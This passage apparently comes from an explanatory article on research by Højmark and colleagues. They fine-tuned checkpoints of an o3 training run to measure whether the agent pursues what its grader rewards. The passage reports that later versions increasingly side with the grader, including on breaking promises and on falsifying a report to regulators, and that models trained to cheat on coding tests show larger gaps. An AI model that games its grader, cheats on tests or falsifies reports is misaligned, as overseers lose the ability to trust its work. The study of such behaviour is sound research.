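Whether the late version keeps a promise depends heavily on what it believes the grader rewards. A second test, in which the agent could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the agent increasingly chose what the grader preferred, while its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed little. This is evidence against the idea that later versions simply respond more strongly to whatever the documents contain.

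To check the method, they trained three other models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. They also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one set of short tasks, that training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 points to 86 for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

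This explanation of what an agent pursues doesn't rely on the agent's own account or on a model of the environment. However, it requires permission to fine-tune the agent, and the fine-tuned copies may differ from the original in more than the intended belief. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and the figures don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

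A gap near zero would be hard to interpret, because the agent might not tend to pursue what the grader rewards, or it might have failed to recall the documents while working on the task. Højmark and colleagues found that agents could answer questions about the documents correctly and still not use that information in a task, and they suspect this happens more often in complex environments.
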